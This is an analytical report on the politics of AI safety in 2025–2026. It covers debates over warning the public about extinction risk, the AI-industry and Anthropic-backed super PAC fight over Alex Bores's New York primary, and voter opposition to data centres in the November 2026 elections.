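Soares and Seth Herd disagree less than they seem to, because a campaigner can say politely that AI might kill everyone. Herd advised campaigners to sound humble. Soares explains in a note that he means courage in what campaigners say, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause backlash.

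Another argument for addressing the public doesn't depend on people understanding extinction risk. A hostile public can slow AI development without agreeing on a policy, because politicians hesitate to help an unpopular industry and companies fear new laws. Employees may also find it easier to speak out when they expect sympathy. Public anger blocks proposals more easily than it produces them, so it may help those who want AI to advance more slowly. But it can just as easily block a useful safety measure, or lead companies to improve only their advertising.

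### Starting with everyday harms

Some advocates take a middle position, wanting to involve the public but raise extinction later. The Social Change Lab tested how strongly different AI harms moved 3,467 British adults to act, and extinction came last. A campaign could begin with a familiar harm, and experts could then turn the public pressure into rules that also cover catastrophe.

Britain offers a precedent. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online, and her father campaigned for safer platforms. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covered much more than the content that had harmed her and gave a regulator wide powers over online services. However, the Act's supporters had always wanted to regulate those services, whereas a parent who wants chatbots kept away from children has no particular reason to support limits on how AI companies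 train their models.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs and surveillance overlap with worries about extinction, because all of them concern people losing control to machines. It cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

A broad movement also needs a shared goal. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an interviewee explains that climate groups can use very different tactics because they all want to limit warming. AI campaigners have no equivalent shared goal. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Miotti replied that slowing down would not address the risk of extinction and that only a ban would.

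These positions make different predictions, and some of them can be checked.

| Prediction | Source | Evidence by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public campaigns will divide voters by party | *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* | Annenberg's surveys found no wider party gap on regulation in the summer of 2026 than early in the year |
| Officials will dismiss public support as astroturf, and moderate groups will suffer | Leicht | Industry figures blame "doomers", but Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors a year after the book |
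| Politicians will take extinction seriously when people state it plainly | MIRI | Some did in 2026, after the hack |
| People who join over everyday harms will later support rules on catastrophe | Advocates of starting with everyday harms | Nobody seems to have followed such people over time |

Party leaders are closer to splitting along party lines than voters are. Trump has dismissed the warnings, while Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar proposed the bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit on AI and democracy, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field. But FLI's assembly in Washington that September scheduled Sanders alongside Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

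Soares's prediction is hard to test, as his own examples show. He noted that Ted Cruz had asked Musk about killer robots in January 2025, in a rather dismissive conversation, and that J.D. Vance had doubted whether America could pause if China did not. By September 2026, Cruz was calling the danger "scary stuff" on television and Vance was telling companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein. Soares had hoped for such a change by the end of 2025, but it came later, after a major incident, so plain speaking may have contributed little to it.

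### When some campaigners are more radical

Leicht also worries that if a few protesters do something outrageous, the public and politicians may blame everyone who works on AI safety. But a movement's most extreme groups, which social scientists call its *radical flank*, could also make moderate groups look more reasonable by comparison.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how radical groups affect support for moderate groups in the same movement in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights or climate movement. People supported the moderate group more when the radical group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property. These tactics made the moderate group seem less radical by comparison. An extreme agenda without extreme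 tactics did not increase support for the moderate group.

A real protest produced a smaller version of the same result. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the people whose support rose tended to be those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The whole country could see the protest, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and something else in the news could have caused the 2.6-point rise.

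Radical groups usually lose support themselves. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that held them, because observers identified less with the protesters. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of black-led protests in the 1960s, found that violence can also harm the wider cause. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5%. Violent protests probably shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9% in 1968, enough to elect Richard Nixon.

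None of these studies is about AI, but they suggest that a blockade by StopAI could help ControlAI if people see the two as separate. Leicht sets the same condition but doubts that it holds for AI safety, because few outsiders can tell the groups apart and the same donors fund many of them. By contrast, Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25.

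Violence is the bigger danger. In 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed "doomers" for inflaming people. We can't estimate from one attack how many readers a book makes violent, but one attack is enough for an opponent to use in an advertisement.

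### Do warnings speed up AI?

A final objection is that people who hear that AI could overpower humanity may decide to build it first. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the other author of the book, had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the safety movement does have ties to companies building AI. The Inquirer notes that Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the movement's largest donors.

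Those warnings reached a small circle of founders and investors when few others took human-level AI seriously. By 2026, investors could see from the companies' revenues that AI was powerful, so another warning probably added little. Governments may be easier to influence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Campaigners had made the word famous, though Trump seemed not to know its technical meaning and had favoured rapid development long before.

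Whether a warning speeds up development should depend on which part of it the listener believes. Suppose an official is deciding whether to fund a project at cost $K$. Let $u$ be the chance, in her view, that AI will become as powerful as the campaigners claim, and $c$ the chance that its builders could control it. She expects a gain $G$ if they control it and a loss $L$ if they do not. She funds the project if

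$$u\,[\,cG-(1-c)L\,] > K.$$

Suppose $G$ and $L$ are 100, $K$ is 10, and she puts the chance of control at 80%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will become that powerful, the left side is 6 and she declines. A warning that raises this chance to 50% backfires, because the left side rises to 30 and she funds the project. If the warning also lowers her estimate of the chance of control to 40%, the left side is −10 and she declines again.

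The calculation changes when she has a rival. If she is sure that China will build the same system and that she will suffer the full loss if it succeeds, she loses an average of 50 by declining to build it and 20 by building it, even with only a 40% chance of controlling it. Vance described roughly this fear in 2025, and it could lead a government that fully accepts the danger to build the system anyway. Miotti therefore wants any American ban to come with international agreements that stop other countries from building superintelligence.

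## Alex Bores and the super PACs: opponents with money

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million in initial funding. NOTUS reported that its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had pushed through an AI safety law. Bores narrowly lost a primary for Congress the following June. His race is the clearest American case of opponents mobilising against an AI safety legislator, but the effect of their money is hard to determine.

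### The RAISE Act and Leading the Future

Alex Bores, a former engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. It resembles California's SB 53. In October 2025, Bores entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the House. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December.

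Leading the Future wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. In an early advertisement against Bores, the group warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

Four people supplied about 93% of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs reported raising. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker that the technology writer Molly White builds from election filings, lists the large donations. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million in two instalments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million in September 2025.

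Leading the Future claimed more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total includes affiliated groups, one of which, the nonprofit Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors. The network spends on Democratic races through the super PAC Think Big and on Republican races through American Mission.

### Anthropic and Public First

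Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, announced an opposing network, Public First, in November 2025. It supports stricter oversight of AI and opposes any federal freeze on state laws unless it comes with adequate federal safeguards. It has a Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values.

Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) puts the company's contributions at $40 million by August, but *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said at the end of June that Anthropic had given nothing since the first $20 million. Anthropic may have given more between then and August, but the lower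 figure is better documented.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the $20 million came on the condition that Public First Action not use it to influence federal elections. The condition matters less than it seems to, because money that pays for public education frees other donations for campaigning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million directly to the network's lead super PAC in May, and several employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars each in June. But Jobs and Democracy PAC received $15.4 million of its $20.7 million from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, so the filings don't name the original donors of about three-quarters of its money. The network campaigns for transparency in AI, but it disclosed less about its donors than Leading the Future, most of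 whose money came from named people.

A news report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office describes the two networks' policies as closer than the labels "pro-regulation" and "anti-regulation" suggest. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. They disagree most sharply over whether federal law should override state laws like Bores's.

### Who spent what in Manhattan

New York's 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person of any district in the country. It is so Democratic that whoever wins the Democratic primary normally wins the seat.

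Leading the Future spent first. By the time Jobs and Democracy PAC put $450,000 into the race, its opponents had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* gives the totals as of early June, and the two trackers built on election filings give the final totals.

| Date (2026) | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
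|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $3.01 million |
| Final total | $8.2 million | $13.2 million (Citation Needed) or $15.03 million (Transformer) |

News stories put Public First's spending at $13 million or $15 million, depending on which tracker they used. Neither tracker explains the difference. Super PACs file a separate report for each round of spending and sometimes amend it, so the trackers may have handled some reports differently. The Federal Election Commission also asked Jobs and Democracy PAC about the timing of some of its reports that spring. By either figure, Public First outspent Leading the Future by at least 60%.

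Most of Public First's money came very late. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, shows a running total of $3.9 million for the race. At least $9 million more appears to have followed in the two weeks before the primary on 23 June.

You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto investor Chris Larsen, had also spent $1.9 million to help Bores by early June, and a group called Dream NYC had spent about $580,000. According to Jenkins, AI-focused groups that backed Bores spent nearly $19 million in total, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him.

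Employees of AI companies also gave to Bores's own campaign. By early June it had received 56 contributions from Anthropic staff, totaling $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI staff, totaling $57,500. OpenAI's president, meanwhile, was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores.

### What the advertisements said

The warning about a patchwork of state rules concerned AI, but another advertisement attacked Bores for working at Palantir, which supplies technology that the immigration agency ICE uses in deportations. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* reports that current and former Palantir employees called the advertisement highly deceptive, because the company was much less involved with ICE when Bores worked there. One of Leading the Future's backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

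Leading the Future planned to campaign on whatever was likely to resonate with voters, even if that meant not mentioning AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The ad mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports.

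By August 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 ads that AI super PACs ran in federal and state races. Most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. There seems to be no separate count for the Bores race, where AI probably came up more often than in other races.

Such advertisements work because AI has low salience. A Manhattan Democrat who wants AI regulated and detests ICE might like Bores more if Think Big told her that he would regulate AI companies too strictly, but she might stop supporting him if it tells her that he helped build tools for deportations. She doesn't follow AI policy, so she has no reason to wonder who paid for the message. A former Palantir employee told Fast Company that viewers like him would not suspect people with interests in Palantir and the wider industry of funding it.

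In the first section's model, the advertisement changes the voter's view of the candidates on immigration, which she weighs more heavily than AI, and leaves $w_{\text{AI}}$ and $d_{\text{AI}}$ unchanged. The industry can therefore punish a legislator for a popular law without persuading anyone that the law is bad.

### Why Bores lost

Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came a close second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, was a distant third.

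Voters who cared about AI had little reason to prefer Bores to Lasher. Axios reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. After winning, he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them "when it comes to protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". The difference between the two candidates on AI, $d_{\text{AI}}$, was close to zero, so the result doesn't show whether voters support AI safety laws.

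Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to the effort to elect him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that observers expected Lasher to win. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's together brought the spending that helped Lasher to about $18 million, roughly equal to the outside money for Bores.

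Bores had weak support from local donors. City & State (2026) found in February that 16% of the money he had raised came from Manhattan, compared with 41% for Schlossberg and 68% for Lasher. The money from Anthropic's allies may also have put off some voters. His campaign had never planned to make AI safety its main theme, according to The Verge Today, but the super PACs' fight made him known for it.

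Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin is an ally of Bores, and little-known candidates in crowded fields often start in single digits and rise. But he has a point, because without the attacks Public First might never have spent $13 million or more on a state assemblyman. The whole fight, including the response, may have gained Bores votes even if the advertisements against him lost him some.

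### The record over the whole cycle

Two days after the November election, each network claimed success. NDTV Profit gives the totals for both, and Citation Needed gives the part that appears in federal super PAC filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Tracked federal super PAC spending | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
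| Share of tracked spending on the Bores race | 22% | 56% |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

The federal super PAC filings don't cover spending on state races or spending by the nonprofits, which may explain much of the gap between the first two rows. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of the count.

Neither percentage measures influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and a candidate who would have won anyway counts as a success. Suppose that candidates in safe races win 95% of the time and candidates in close ones 50%, whatever any super PAC does. A network that backs 40 safe candidates and eight in close races can then expect

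$$40 \times 0.95 + 8 \times 0.5 = 42 \text{ wins out of } 48.$$

A network that backs four safe candidates and 13 in close races can expect

$$4 \times 0.95 + 13 \times 0.5 = 10.3 \text{ wins out of } 17.$$

These splits are invented, but they give results within one win of each network's real record. So the difference between 85% and 59% could exist even if neither network changed the outcome of any race.

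Close races are a better test, and Leading the Future did badly in them. It spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in heavily Republican South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Republicans it backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But Republicans did very badly overall that night, and Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races.

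Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. It also supported Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary. They are its best examples because they had records on AI and at least Foushee faced a serious contest. But over half of its tracked federal spending went to supporting Bores, who lost to a candidate who supported the same AI law he did.

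A network may also back a safe incumbent to gain a hearing when Congress writes a law, rather than to win a seat. This support doesn't guarantee that a politician will take the network's side. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

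### What the fight cost the industry

In September 2026, the Brockmans backed out of giving Leading the Future the second $25 million they had pledged. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes an internal message in which Greg Brockman wrote that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here".

NDTV Profit describes massive pushback from OpenAI employees after the Bores race. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* reports that some of it took place on the company's internal Slack, where staff warned that the political attacks were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. The Bores race may not have been the only reason for the anger, since the hack of Hugging Face came between the primary and Brockman's decision.

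The lost pledge was three times what Leading the Future had spent against Bores. Losing it probably didn't stop any advertisements in 2026, because the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million left. The loss will matter more if the network wants to spend heavily in 2028.

Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. He had given only $500,000, but a network that claims to support both parties needs Democrats among its donors. CoinDesk's *El principal donante demócrata abandona el Super PAC de Cripto* (2024) reports that he had already quit Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, in 2024 over its plan to spend $12 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. His second departure therefore reflects his loyalty to Democrats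 as much as his views on AI.

The attacks also helped the other side raise money. Public First Action had hoped to raise $50 million. In June it said it had raised $80 million, and its organisers attributed this to a backlash against the industry's spending. That month, two Democratic operatives founded another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, to oppose Leading the Future. The new group's supporters included current and former OpenAI employees and a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

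### Did warnings or bills create these opponents?

Leading the Future is the kind of opponent that people fear an awareness campaign will create. If public alarm about extinction had created it, we would expect it to appear after the best-known warnings and target the people who gave them, whereas an opponent created by proposed laws would more likely appear after fights over bills and target the bills' sponsors.

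The second account fits the dates better. The pause letter and the statement on extinction came out in the spring of 2023, and no super PAC of this kind appeared for more than two years. The fight over SB 1047 followed in 2024, and the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws on 1 July 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz made their first donations on 22 August, about seven weeks after that vote. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the statement against superintelligence came out after the donations, that autumn.

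The network may instead have appeared in 2025 because the industry had learned a method from Fairshake's success in 2024, and because donors often organise the year before an election. But that would not explain why the network cared so much about state laws.

The organisers also talk mostly about laws. The network says it opposes "policies that stifle innovation", as well as policies that help China overtake America in AI or delay the technology's benefits. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) adds that the network objects to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". A group funded by AI investors would naturally describe its interests this way, but legislation does affect those interests, because strict requirements could slow the release of new models and reduce profits. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group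 Chamber of Progress, thinks the network was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI bills.

Leading the Future's choice of targets also supports this. Bores had led the work on a law, and he hadn't planned to campaign on AI safety. In Citation Needed's figures for 50 federal races, nearly all the money the group spent opposing candidates went against him. It does not appear to have attacked Lasher, who only co-sponsored the law.

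One piece of counterevidence is that existential risk was on the founders' minds. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes an August 2025 Washington Post article saying the group aimed "to quash a philosophical debate" over the risk of AI overpowering humanity. But the article says this debate had divided the technology industry, so the founders already knew the argument from colleagues and rivals. Industry insiders who think the argument is wrong can oppose it without being provoked by a public campaign.

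Worry about extinction contributed indirectly to the industry's opposition, because people who worried about it helped write SB 1047 and fund Public First. Staying quiet in public would probably not have prevented that opposition, since the companies fought SB 1047 when few voters had heard of it. Campaigners would have had to stop proposing laws, which would have defeated the purpose of the campaign.

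Later events don't suggest that public alarm brought in much more industry money either. Brockman cancelled his pledge in September 2026, when warnings about extinction were more prominent than ever before. Leading the Future announced a $2 million campaign for Republican Senate candidates that month, and its new super PAC for supporters of data centres began advertising in October, but it already had this money. Alarm could still increase industry spending if donors decide that worried voters make strict laws more likely.

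### Legislators who are never attacked

Molly White pointed out before the primary that defeating one junior congressman would hardly change federal law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY* describes a similar view, that some in the industry wanted to make "an early and brutal example" of an opponent.

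Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill. Let $v$ be what the bill is worth to her and $S$ what her seat is worth. Let $g$ be the rise in her chance of re-election from voters who like the bill, $p$ the chance that a super PAC attacks her for it, and $h$ the fall in her chance of re-election if it does. She sponsors the bill if

$$v + gS > p\,h\,S.$$

Suppose $S$ is 100 and $v$ is 1. Few voters care about AI, so $g$ is zero. She thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack, which would lower her chance of re-election by 15 percentage points. The right side is 1.5, so she drops the bill. If nine colleagues are in the same position, they drop their bills too. One earlier attack that all ten legislators remember is enough for the super PAC to stop ten bills without attacking any of them.

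The threat can easily fail, though. If the bill would raise her chance of re-election by one percentage point, the left side becomes 2 and she goes ahead with it. She also goes ahead if she expects a rival network to defend her, so that she would lose five points to an attack instead of 15. An awareness campaign could raise $g$, while Public First's spending on Bores was an attempt to lower $h$.

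Legislators could draw opposite lessons from Bores. He sponsored a safety law and lost, but he started out little known and nearly won, with almost $19 million of help. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said after November that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters "much more" than they feared the industry's spending. He may be right about 2027. It is very hard to check whether the threat of that spending deterred legislators in 2025 and early 2026, because they seldom announce that they have decided not to write a bill.

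### The crypto precedent

Leading the Future openly copied Fairshake and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake also works in both parties and runs ads about subjects other than its own industry. In 2026, Fairshake spent $166 million, about three times as much as Leading the Future.

Bores argues that the method suits crypto better than AI, because AI is a "broad issue" that affects almost everyone. Most voters have no stake in how Congress regulates crypto, so they are unlikely to hold it against a candidate that crypto companies paid for her advertisements. In South Carolina, by contrast, Andrews campaigned on her opponent's ties to the AI industry, calling her "Data Center Darline". Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said progressives had worked to make Leading the Future "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby whose spending has divided Democrats. If they succeed,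 a Democratic primary candidate could lose votes by accepting the network's help, even if its advertisements never mention AI.

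## Data centres and the November 2026 election

Many Americans first treated AI as a political issue when a company wanted to build a data centre near them. Data centres are buildings full of computers that train or run AI models and do other computing work, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Gearino (2026) reports in *'Pitchfork Populism' Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio's U.S. Senate Race* that Ohio's candidates had paid little attention to data centres a year before the election. By October 2026, they were a major issue in a Senate race that could decide control of Congress.

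Local resistance began earlier. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it, found that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion by June, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Part of the increase came from companies building much more by then, which gave opponents more projects to oppose.

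Data centres meet nearly all of Arnold's conditions for latent opinion to become active. The noise starts early, the people who hear it live near one another, and one angry resident can organise the rest. Residents can also find out which local officials approved the site. Extinction, by contrast, is a harm that hasn't happened and would fall on everyone, and no voter could trace it to a particular councillor.

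### What people objected to

In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in their communities. Sixty-five percent opposed building them, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation, which Talking Points Memo (2026) reprinted. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned harm to the environment, such as the loss of local water. Fifteen percent mentioned noise and other damage to their quality of life, 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry, and 10% mentioned utility bills.

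Ten percent is surprisingly low, given how constantly candidates talked about bills. Isabel Nissley, an environment reporter in Ohio, also heard from residents who were afraid of what they would have to cut next if electricity prices kept rising (WVXU, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). Perhaps bills were a bigger grievance in Ohio than elsewhere, or perhaps people who dislike a data centre for several reasons gave the one that came to mind first.

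The researchers report no separate group for people who mentioned extinction. Any who did are probably in the 13%, along with people who simply dislike technology companies. One respondent in the 13% wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to what safety campaigners ask for.

Most Democrats (76%), independents (67%) and Republicans (52%) were opposed. Trump had told Americans that without data centres they could live in "squalor", so at least half of Republicans disagreed with him. CBS News found majorities against new data centres in urban, suburban and rural areas in the states it examined.

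### Ohio: running against a record

Jon Husted was Ohio's lieutenant governor before the state's Republican governor appointed him to J.D. Vance's old Senate seat. His opponent was Sherrod Brown, the former Democratic senator whom the crypto industry had targeted in 2024. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and blamed him for $2.5 billion in tax breaks. One advertisement was almost entirely the loud static hum of a data centre, according to News 5 Cleveland's *As early voting in Ohio begins*.

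Both men had changed their positions. A decade earlier, Brown had celebrated Amazon's investments in central Ohio (WVXU, *Ohio’s U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers*, 2026). Brown said he had supported one project, without big subsidies. Husted, who had once fiercely backed the state's tax break, said in late July that Ohio should stop awarding it and that the companies had "earned that backlash". He then wrote a bill to make data centres pay for the electricity infrastructure they need. The House passed it, but Husted said Democrats blocked it in the Senate.

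By the autumn, both candidates opposed the tax breaks, wanted data centres to pay for their own power, and thought local communities should decide whether to have one. Neither supported the full halt that activists wanted, according to The Highland County Press' *Ohio US Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*. On policy, $d_{\text{AI}}$ had become very small, but Brown kept it above zero by talking about Husted's record as lieutenant governor. Voters have good reason to trust a candidate's record in office more than a position adopted in July of an election year.

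In August, someone leaked a memo from the committee that helps elect Republican senators. It described Jon Husted's Senate race as a dead heat and data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat* (2026) quotes the memo's prediction that if data centres were blamed for a defeat, politicians elsewhere would "not go near the next one". The committee had sent the memo to technology companies to ask for help with the industry's image, so it had a reason to make the problem sound severe. Husted's campaign denied that the issue would decide the race.

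Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). If about one voter in 40 had switched from Brown to Husted, Husted would have won. In the exit poll, 55% of Ohio's voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, so the issue could have decided the race by changing the minds of fewer than one in 20 of them. But one could say the same of petrol prices, so this doesn't show that data centres decided the race.

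### Texas: a pause that ended after the election

Governor Greg Abbott changed his position more than Husted did, then changed it back. Most of the dates below come from Mesa (2026), *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*.

| Date | What Abbott did |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centres |
| November 2025 | Called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" at an event with Google |
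| 30 June 2026 | Called for keeping data centres out of rural neighbourhoods and ending the tax break |
| 3 August | Ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection, and paused approvals for large ones |
| 21 September | Told the state's environmental agency to issue data centres no permits until the audits were complete |
| 3 November | Lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state legislator |
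| 13 November | His office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information |
| By 16 November | The agency was issuing permits again |

In June, a University of Texas poll found that 56% of the state's voters opposed data centres in their communities. Abbott's lead over Hinojosa was slim for a Texas Republican, and Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026) called his August order a ploy to win over voters. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order could delay about 300 large projects but missed many others. The September order appeared to close one gap by covering developers who generate their own electricity and so can avoid waiting for a grid connection.

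Abbott's behaviour fits well with Bouton and colleagues' model of senators who change sides near an election. In the summer of 2026, anger about data centres increased the number of voters who might desert him, and each lost vote mattered more as the election approached. From 4 November, losing voters no longer mattered, at least for the office he had just lost. A governor who had wanted data centres all along would then act as Abbott did.

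Abbott's office said it ended the pause because the grid operator had the information it wanted. By 5 November, the operator had replies from 93% of the projects in the audit. But The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026) reports that Abbott had justified the pause by saying the permitting agency would need to consider that information when it approved permits. The operator didn't plan to publish its findings until 10 December. One of the agency's first approvals after the pause went to a gas-fired power plant for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

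The pause doesn't seem to have helped Abbott much. Hinojosa called it a scam and predicted that Abbott would lift it the day after the election. In October, two advocacy groups found that the agency's automated system was still approving some construction permits. The agency shut the system down, but people were already voting when Hinojosa's campaign put out a release headed *Abbott Scrambles After Data Center Pause Exposed as Lie* (Kubitschek, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, thought Abbott might have done better with an earlier and stronger position, but found it hard to believe that he would have won (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

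Abbott's reversal shows how quickly a politician can respond when voters start to care more about an issue. He went from courting the industry to freezing its permits in ten months, without waiting for the legislature. Because the freeze is not a law, he could also undo it with one letter.

### How many towns voted, and on what

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, and in 40 chose the side that restricted or opposed development, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. This is the best figure because National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same one after officials had counted the votes on all 41. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio.

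Other totals come from trackers that use different definitions or from earlier stages of the count. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* repeats a tally of 47 measures, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* uses a tracker that listed 45. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, gives Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went in favour of limits.

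NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres, but Ballotpedia's list shows at most 37 communities doing so. Ohio's 21 measures came from only 18 communities, and the other 19 restrictive results came from at most 19 more. The 43 is more likely a count of measures, since Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* says that opponents won 43 out of 44.

Several outlets described all of these measures as bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported in its headline that all ten states voted to ban data centres, but every vote was local, and the only restriction to fail was in one of those ten states. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. WVXU's list of the Ohio measures better shows how much the measures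 varied.

| What Ohio communities decided | Measures | Share on the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centres, usually only those above 25 megawatts | 11 | 61–82% |
| Reverse the rezoning of land beside a proposed site (Wilmington) | 4 | At least 79% |
| Reject an agreement or ordinance that favoured data centres | 2 | 82% and 87% |
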